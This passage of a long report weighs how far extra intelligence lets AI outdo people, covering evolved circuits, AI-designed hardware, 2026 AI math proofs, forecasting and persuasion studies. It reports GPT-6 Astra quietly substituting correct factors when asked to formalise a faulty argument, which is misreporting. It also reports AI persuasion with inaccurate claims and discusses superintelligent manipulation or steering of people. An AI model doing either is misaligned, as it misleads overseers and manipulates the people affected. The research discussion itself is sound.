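Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by holding cells at a constant value and checking whether it still functioned. Most of the hundred were unnecessary. But the circuit worked less well when he froze a few cells that no chain of connections linked to the output. These cells presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or through stray electromagnetic fields. Engineers normally try to suppress such effects, but the evolved circuit used them.

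This made the circuit less reliable. It worked only within a range of about 10 degrees Celsius, the range in which it had evolved, and it performed worse when Thompson moved the same configuration to another part of the chip. Further evolution there restored its performance. In later work, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell traced how loops of cells amplified a tiny difference in timing into a clean output, but they did not identify the physical effect that produced the difference.

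The experiment found real room for improvement that conventional designers had left unused, but they had a good reason. A manufacturer wants a design that works on a million chips, in hot rooms and cold ones. Engineers achieve this by ignoring the quirks of any particular piece of silicon, even though it means using more parts.

### Detectors and radio chips

Gravitational-wave detectors look for tiny ripples in space by sending laser light along perpendicular arms, typically several kilometres long, and comparing the beams when they return. A designer must choose which mirrors, lasers and other parts to use and where to put them, and the number of possible arrangements is enormous.

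Mario Krenn and colleagues gave this problem to a computer in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; journal publication 2025). Whether to include a mirror is a yes-or-no decision, and searching through billions of such decisions is hopeless. They turned the design problem into one of gradual adjustment, so that the search can follow the direction of improvement. Roughly, the computer starts with parts in every position and adjusts their properties. If a mirror's reflectivity drops to zero, the mirror is in effect removed from the design without a separate yes-or-no decision.

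The search produced 50 designs that outperform physicists' planned next-generation detectors in simulation. Krenn and colleagues then removed parts that made little difference, to see what the rest were for. They connected some of the working principles to known physics and found others that no human researcher had explored. They explained only some of the designs but published all 50, partly in the hope that other physicists would find more ideas in them. None has been built at full size, so the claimed gains are still predictions.

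Radio chips are further along, because people have manufactured some of the machine's designs. Karahan, Liu and colleagues, in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, say the usual design method takes years of expertise and relies on standard shapes. In their 2024 method, the engineer instead specifies how signals should behave, and the computer searches for a pattern of metal that produces that behaviour. A neural network makes this practical by predicting the response of almost any pattern far faster than a full physics simulation. James (2025) reports that the approach cuts the time and cost of designing wireless chips.

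The finished patterns look like random blotches. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, has said that humans cannot really understand them, and it is true that nobody can look at a blotch and see why it works better than a slightly different one. But the physics is ordinary electromagnetism, and an engineer can simulate any blotch, watch the currents flow and confirm that it will work before making it. On the scale of four grades, the patterns are mostly ideas that nobody had thought of, unlike the air conditioner in the eleventh century, which nobody could have checked.

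*AI-Enabled Inverse Design of Harmonic Terminated mmWave PAs and Frequency Doublers* extends the method to networks that control several frequencies at once, where suitable standard shapes may not exist. Another group has 3D-printed microwave circuits designed in this way. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that these circuits keep performing well despite small variations in manufacturing. Strange-looking designs therefore don't have to be fragile, though Thompson's circuit was weakest in this respect.

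### Useful designs that nobody understands yet

A design can be useful before anyone understands it, whether a person or a machine found it. The Yandruwandha made safe bread from nardoo without knowing about vitamins. But a search program can produce dozens of working designs in the time it takes a physicist to understand one, so the number of useful but unexplained devices could grow even if people could eventually explain every one.

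People have since explained much of what looked opaque at first, including some of the detectors and a good deal of Thompson's circuit. This mildly supports the doubt that any ideas are permanently beyond human understanding, but the sample is badly skewed. Researchers study the designs they seem most likely to be able to explain, and all of these machines worked on small problems that humans had set. A superintelligence might work on problems that people would not know how to pose.

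Until people understand a design, they have to rely on tests, which cover only the conditions the tester thought of. Thompson's circuit would have looked perfect if he had tested it only at his laboratory's temperature.

### From exact rules to open-ended engineering

Krenn and colleagues expect a search like theirs to succeed when it has an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a precisely defined goal. Chess and Go fully meet all three conditions. The rules serve as the simulator, so a move that wins in simulation also wins in a real match, and nobody disputes what counts as winning.

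Most engineering problems have plenty of possible designs but fall short on the other two conditions. A simulator leaves things out, and a powerful search tends to find designs that look better than they are because of those omissions. Suppose a million designs are equally good, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount, typically about 5 per cent. The highest-scoring design will appear about 24 per cent better than average, entirely because of error. Searching more designs increases this error. Real simulators also make systematic mistakes, which a search can exploit too. This is one reason people who design proteins by computer still have to make and test the molecules.

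Testing on real hardware, as Thompson did, avoids the simulator's errors, but a design can come to depend on the test conditions. Thompson tested on one patch of one chip in one room, and his circuit came to depend on all three. He could have scored every candidate on several chips at several temperatures, which would have favoured sturdier designs but multiplied the number of tests. That is practical for a circuit that takes seconds to test, but it would be far too expensive for an aircraft engine or a drug. KataGo's defeats suggest that even unlimited practice with exact rules can leave large gaps if the practice games never lead to the situations an opponent would choose.

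The third condition is harder to fix with more computing. A physicist can express a detector's sensitivity to certain signals as a number to maximise. A hospital or a power station has to satisfy many people who want different things and often find out what they want only after using the building for a while. A machine might get better than people at working out such goals, but AlphaZero's chess and the blotches on a radio chip provide little evidence either way, because humans supplied the goal in both cases.

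## Mathematical proofs produced by AI

Mathematics suits machine search almost as well as chess does, because a computer can check whether a proof written in a formal language is valid, without any experiments. Unlike a chess move, a proof can settle a question that people have worked on for a century. If extra cognition brings large gains anywhere, they should appear early in mathematics.

### The record up to late 2026

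In about fourteen months, AI went from solving very few research-level problems with known answers to solving nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 such problems, in July 2025, and the best system scored about 5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The second test was slightly different, because Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected Tier 4 set of 43. Errors in the original test may explain some of the early failures, but surely not most of them.

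People had already solved every Tier 4 problem, so open problems are a better test of whether a machine can go beyond people. AI did much worse on those. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, working within a fixed budget, solved two of the 68 problems in Epoch's set of unsolved problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

The famous successes came on problems that the companies chose, sometimes with enormous budgets. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* to have solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI says it can. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inwards and speeds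 up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. An outside force has to push the fluid, which the terms of the prize allow.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Producing a version that a computer could check took another 17 hours. This was a collective effort in Bostrom's sense, so it is weak evidence about the returns to intelligence.

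Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Clay said three days later that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Credit is also disputed. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had released AI-assisted results on related equations. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts the pair kept in its coding tool, and OpenAI denies that it did. On 20 November the two posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. They had not yet released a data file that a key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the paper.

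In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) puts the number of results at 377, most from a single prompt. In mid-November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that many had not yet gone through the usual tests for computer-checked proofs, so the total is still mainly OpenAI's claim.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The true count strays above and below this estimate, but by as little as possible if the hypothesis is true. Alpöge chose the approach and worked on it with Claude for months. By his account, Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and supplied steps in areas of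 mathematics he had not mastered.

### What was new in the unit-distance proof

Outside experts have publicly examined an earlier AI result, from May 2026, more closely than any other. It concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid can have many pairs of points the same distance apart because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², so each point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If the grid is scaled so that √65 becomes 1, there are about eight unit-distance pairs for every point. Other numbers have more such sums, but they need bigger grids, and the number of pairs per point grows slowly. Erdős showed that the number of pairs among *n* points can reach *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*), where *c* is a constant.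 The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that the same holds for any arrangement.

OpenAI's researchers gave a model the conjecture and left it to work alone, according to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*. The model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number.

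The new arrangement starts as a grid in many dimensions, which is then flattened onto a plane. Some invented numbers show why more dimensions help. Suppose each added dimension multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of unit-distance neighbours each point has by 1.1. With *d* dimensions, there are *n* = 1,000^*d* points, and each has 1.1^*d* neighbours, which equals *n*^0.0138. The total number of unit-distance pairs is therefore proportional to *n*^1.0138, and this exponent stays the same however large *d* gets.

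The hard part is finding grids that don't become too sparse as the dimension rises. The proof takes them from number fields, which are number systems made by extending the fractions to include roots of polynomials. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed that some of these systems form endless towers, in which each system is larger than the last but a standard measure of sparseness stays constant.

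In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof, which they checked themselves. They trace its crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to Golod and Shafarevich and to two more recent groups of number theorists. So the model used known ideas to answer a question about points in the plane. It found a connection that everyone had missed for 80 years rather than a new concept.

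People could build on the proof almost at once. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin worked out an explicit exponent of 1.014114. The best proven upper limit is still *n*^(4/3), which leaves a wide gap between the two bounds. The gain is also small at ordinary sizes. Leaving constant factors aside, an exponent of 1.014 instead of 1 adds about a fifth to the number of pairs for a million points.

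Another AI system later seems to have found the same route. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a set of cooperating agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that arrived at the same central plan after 15 rounds of exploration without internet access. This claim comes from the developers' own report about a draft, and they already knew the conjecture was false, which may have affected how they set up the run. If the report is right, the idea did not depend on one exceptional model.

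Experts mostly praised the unit-distance proof. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called it a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result from an AI working alone that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

Henry Yuen, an expert in another field, had a similar impression of a different OpenAI proof. In 2016 he proved a weak version of a theorem about quantum games, and he always meant to return to the strong version. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably collectively knew. He presumed that the proof was correct but had not yet digested it, and he found the model's published reasoning "interesting but opaque".

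### What a computer check guarantees

Several of these results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a statement such as "there are infinitely many primes" becomes an expression with one exact meaning. A proof is another expression, and a small program called the kernel checks it against the statement using fixed logical rules. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, or how many earlier attempts failed.

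Some gaps remain, but software can look for most of them. An author can write "sorry" in place of an unproved step or add an extra axiom, and a scan finds both. The kernel itself could also have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have therefore written versions of it in several languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

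People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended, and it is easy to get this wrong. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation of a statement that involves subtraction can change its meaning. This danger was small for the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written a formal statement of it for Lean's shared library, Mathlib, the year before, when there was no proof to fit the statement to.

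The checks on Alpöge's proof were thorough. The day after he released it, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check on his university's computers. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. These checks are far better evidence than Anthropic's word or Alpöge's confidence. Not everyone trusts such checks in general, though. The forum post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof of something important will pass the standard checking tools and fool experts for at least two days.

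A successful Lean check also doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to put a faulty argument into Lean. The argument was for a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but it wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When *x* is 0, the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. Astra quietly used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof.

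Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of one function using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs five and so is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but the theorem is currently more certain than the written proof.

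### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Long before these models existed, mathematicians had proofs that nobody could easily survey. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer check each one, which many of their colleagues disliked. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. This settled most remaining doubts about the theorem but didn't give a simple reason why four colours are enough.

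The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, didn't rely mainly on computers but was just as hard to take in as proofs that did. About a hundred mathematicians wrote it, in several hundred papers totalling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced its completion in 1983, but one part had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith didn't fill until 2004. Still, each finished part had somebody who understood it.

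Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. He warned that his own summary of some parts "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

However, the first version was much longer than the argument required. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein reports that it passed every check. At ten words a line and the reading speed assumed earlier in this report, that cuts the reading time from nearly five years to about a week. Some of what is left is probably detail that a human reader would skip. Formal proofs tend to be longer than human ones. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor, and the blog Computational Complexity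 (2026) suggests that it is very large in some fields.

Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. At the end of November 2026, people therefore had only a partial explanation of the proof and had to rely on the code for the rest.

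### Whether a proof nobody understands is worth having

Mathematicians disagree sharply about releasing a proof that its author doesn't fully understand. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous." Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin. He compared Alpöge to somebody who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf without claiming to have written it.

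James Maynard of Oxford was excited by the proof and 98 or 99 per cent sure that it was correct. But hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, and he had wanted to know why it is true. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, has compared one of the recent AI results to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes him as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

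Alpöge doesn't really defend the proof as mathematics either. He has said the code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof. By December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to give him the prize. Its president said the prize's rules date from "a pre-AI era".

Tao's complaint seems right about a proof when it first appears, but less so afterwards. The unit-distance proof started as a machine's output and is now a short paper that a number theorist can read and improve. In September OpenAI posted a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) already applies that proof's method to another of Erdős's questions. According to the paper's acknowledgements, the observation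 that made this possible, the write-up and the Lean version came from work with Claude, so it is hard to tell how much of the learning was human.

The traditional way of checking proofs also has problems. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Later that month, it was still unclear how serious the problems were.

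### Where the proofs fall on the scale

The unit-distance proof belongs to the first grade of ideas, those that nobody had thought of. Experts understood it soon after seeing it, and every ingredient was already in the literature.

The Riemann proof is harder to classify. It could turn out to be unlearnable in practice, but a few weeks is far too short a time to tell, and the proof has quickly become shorter, which suggests that much of its difficulty came from unnecessary material. Tao's first impression was that it draws on large parts of modern number theory. That would make it demanding even for specialists, but it wouldn't show that the proof contains a concept they couldn't learn.

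The proof does not fit the second grade, ideas that people cannot recognise as solutions when shown, because mathematicians confirmed it within a day by running a checker. Nobody could tell by reading its 17 million lines that they prove anything. The mathematicians were like the metalworker with his drawing of a radio, except that they could test what they had been given. The check was also better than switching on a radio or testing Thompson's circuit at one temperature, because a valid proof covers every case. Medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean, so an unexplained answer there would still need experiments.

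None of these results is evidence for the fourth grade. Nobody has shown that people with unlimited time to study the Riemann proof would still be unable to understand it.

The evidence about returns to intelligence is stronger, at least within mathematics. Machines solved problems that many capable people had worked on for decades, so human mathematicians were not close to the limit of what can be proved. Whether this skill extends beyond mathematics is disputed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks that solving the Riemann hypothesis was the obvious warning sign, chosen in advance, of dangerously advanced AI. The article takes this view seriously but also considers a world in which models can prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

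Proving even a very hard theorem may add little to what people can do. Many published results already assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof would make them certain without changing what they predict. Real fluids never reach infinite speed, so engineers will keep designing aircraft with the Navier–Stokes equations even if someone proves that the equations allow it.

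## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of the human ceiling

Luck plays no part in whether a proof is valid, but it does affect elections and arguments between people. Even a perfect forecaster would get some elections wrong, because a close result can depend on the weather or an unplanned remark. Forecasting and persuasion may therefore leave much less room to outperform humans than mathematics does.

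### The claim that people are near the limit

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can far surpass people in relatively few real-world tasks, as it did in chess. In many other tasks, they think, much of the error is "irreducible" because the events are partly random, and people are already close to the lowest error possible.

A common scoring rule for forecasts, the Brier score, shows what irreducible error means. It is the square of the gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the score to expect on average is

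*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster would score 0.21 on average, and somebody who says 60 per cent would score 0.22. A superintelligence could improve on that person by only 0.01.

But the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose people give each of a large group of events a 70 per cent chance, and 70 per cent of them happen. Half of the events might be of a kind that happens 95 per cent of the time, and the other half of a kind that happens 45 per cent of the time. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart would have an average score of about 0.15 instead of 0.21. Human scores alone therefore can't show how close people are to the limit, because an undiscovered pattern looks just like chance.

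"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at geopolitical forecasting, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It predicts the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The paper treats the self-interest condition as important, and objects that tests of AI persuasion often ask only whether people believe a claim afterwards, or ask for a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often make anyway. It also acknowledges uncertainty about how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as a persuader's limited patience.

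### Noise and long-range plans

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply a similar argument to strategy. They accept that AI may far surpass people at processing information, but they think this advantage shrinks as plans reach further into the future. Forecasting errors grow with time until even the most sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb, and extra skill helps most on questions that are neither obvious nor nearly impossible to predict.

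Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The AI executive might choose a strategy it could justify only with an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, as a chess program might justify sacrificing its queen. This would be an idea of the second grade, which people could not recognise as a solution even when shown it. They doubt that such strategies would often work outside games, because some unforeseen event would upset the plan long before it succeeded.

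Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

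AI Impacts' wiki page *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) agrees that extra intelligence may bring less benefit in unpredictable fields, but points out that good rules of thumb are also hard to find. It adds that the Swedish scores could reflect a trade-off between intelligence and other useful qualities, such as charisma, and considers it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. The Swedish scores also cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it.

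### How fast small errors grow

The idea that skill loses its value over long horizons has an exact form for chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in measuring the system now is δ₀, then after a time *t* it is about δ₀e^(λ*t*), where λ is the rate of growth. If a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerated size Δ, it stays useful for a time

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

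Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends this horizon by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. Another thousandfold improvement adds only the same amount again.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's round bumpers. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of roughly 244 million, to the size of a bumper. A player who could measure the ball's position a thousand times more precisely could predict only about four more bounces.

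Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some abilities have a low ceiling for any intellect. After about ten days, a location's historical averages predict its weather better than simulations do. Quantum physics also limits how precisely anyone can measure the starting conditions for a forecast. They allow that a superintelligence might predict a chaotic system's overall statistics better than people can, although in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

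Heninger and Johnson think chaos might also make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, usually with a characteristic time 1/λ of less than a second, according to AI Impacts. Where a brain behaves this way, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would soon stop matching the original, so a machine could not find the perfect words by testing them on a simulated listener. It is still unknown how much of the brain's behaviour depends on chaos. Manipulation also may not require such a simulation, since human con artists do well without one.

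### Steering instead of predicting

The usual reply is that capable agents rarely need long forecasts. In the comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader points out that a pinball expert keeps the ball in the parts of the table where they can control it. Another says a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable.

Outside influence can also stabilize a chaotic system. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, normally swings unpredictably, but *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* notes that rapid vibration can hold it upright. The same essay objects that the argument from chaos would also count against human planning, since humans can't predict chaotic systems either, yet they still plan. To show that a superintelligence would gain little, someone would have to show that humans have already found nearly all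 the useful regularities in the world, and the essay says there is no good reason to believe that.

The agent has to keep steering, though. On a companion page, AI Impacts says that people might be controllable without being predictable, but only if each correction arrives within the time 1/λ. A reader of the original essay adds that other agents can counteract the steering, and that a retreat into nature might be enough to help someone think clearly again.

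Chaos rules out a machine getting a factory by saying one perfectly chosen sentence that sets off a long chain of accidents. It is a much weaker objection to a machine that keeps observing the world and corrects its course every day, as people do when they sail a boat or run a company.

### AI against human forecasters

Humans were still better forecasters than AI in February, when Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, launched a new test of AI. Metaculus projected that AI might pass its general community by April and its selected professional forecasters by mid-2027. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that the best AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

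On 5 September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Entrants earned points for how close their forecasts were to the truth and how long they stayed close, so getting the right answer in May earned more than getting it in August. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system alone in less than 150 hours and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

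A ranking doesn't show how much more accurate the winner was, and luck matters a lot in a single tournament. The human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and a four-month cup can't test forecasts about the next ten years. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares these cups to exhibition matches.

The essay attributes AI's advantage mainly to speed. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take the essay's author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The author used to think that human judgement was more important than such research, but now suspects that people often use judgement because they don't have time for the full analysis.

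Earlier evidence suggested that ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters, the people with the best records, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. In a purely chaotic system, forecasting five times as far ahead would require enormously more precision. If the tolerated error were ten times the regular forecasters' initial error, for example, the superforecasters' initial error would have to be 10,000 times smaller. Superforecasters surely don't measure the world 10,000 times better than other people, so world events must be much more regular than pinball, at least over a year.

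AI has so far succeeded on questions about what will happen. Choosing between actions takes conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone took a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

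### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on a much larger scale. The preprint, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

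The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the non-political chat did, and AI raised it by another 4.6 points. AI led professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. After accounting for chance, Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual in the first two experiments who was more persuasive than the AI systems were on average.

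The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After eight hours of this, the debaters' scores were slightly higher, but the change could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the length and speed of their replies. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit also cut its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well across both humans and machines. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones. In Bostrom's terms, the AI's advantage looks like one of speed rather than quality, since sentence for sentence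 it was about as persuasive as a very good human.

In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

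Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

### How the predictions have fared

The prediction about forecasting has not clearly failed. It concerns geopolitical events and applies most strongly to teams of trained people with tools, whereas the Metaculus Cup mixed many subjects and its human entrants weren't a trained team. The draw on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark could also mean that humans and machines have both reached the same limit. But it fits equally well with AI still improving and just now passing a steady human level, and AI was behind only a few months earlier. If AI goes well past the best human teams,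 Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about how close people were to the limit.

These experiments don't refute the persuasion prediction as worded, because nobody in them acted seriously against their own interests. Persuading people to give away part of a £1 bonus is almost exactly the kind of test that Narayanan and Kapoor had already called uninformative.

However, the results count against the reasoning behind the prediction. Human performance clearly wasn't at the limit in changing opinions by text, although Narayanan and Kapoor named persuasion as a field where it essentially is. Speed seems to have accounted for nearly all of AI's lead in persuasion, and it seems to be AI's main advantage in forecasting, although they argued that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas because few tasks need very fast calculation or reactions.

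They could answer that slow typing is one of the minor human failings they wanted to allow for. The experiments did make people slower than they had to be. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and each worked alone. A team with a library of prepared answers might have closed some of the gap, though employing it would cost much more than running the program. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their persuaders were talking to strangers. A friend or family doctor might do much better, and so might anyone talking in person.

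### How small edges add up

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI can only ever be slightly better than people at these tasks, a slight advantage can become large through repetition, which is how casinos make money. If one of two competing sides has a 51 per cent chance of winning each of a series of equal, independent decisions, it has about a 54 per cent chance of winning more than half of 100 decisions, and about a 98 per cent chance of winning more than half of 10,000.

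Reinvested gains grow faster still. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. A thousand successive gains of 1.1 per cent would produce that return, although the real bets were surely much less even. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people tend to hear about such results because they are extreme. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, made a more ordinary 6 per cent on $100,000 between June and September.

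A trader's edge also tends to shrink as other traders buy the same tools, and a small market can't absorb very large bets. Outside markets, the decisions that matter most are often few and connected. A government fights few wars, and its forecasts will fail together if they all rely on one mistaken assumption. Some decisions also take years to show a result, which leaves little time to build on a small gain.

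Persuasion can be repeated many more times than war can. A shift of 1.9 points on an agreement scale after several months is small and doesn't show how people would vote, but an AI system can talk to millions of people repeatedly. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or only renew it. People would also have to agree to talk, and participants in these experiments were paid about £12 an hour.

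## How far thinking can replace experiment

AI's advantage in forecasting comes mainly from working faster through facts that people have already gathered. In science, the data needed to settle a question often doesn't exist yet, and somebody has to run an experiment to get it. A superintelligence could skip some experiments if it learned more from existing observations than people do, or if it could calculate what the experiments would show.

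### What a falling apple can reveal

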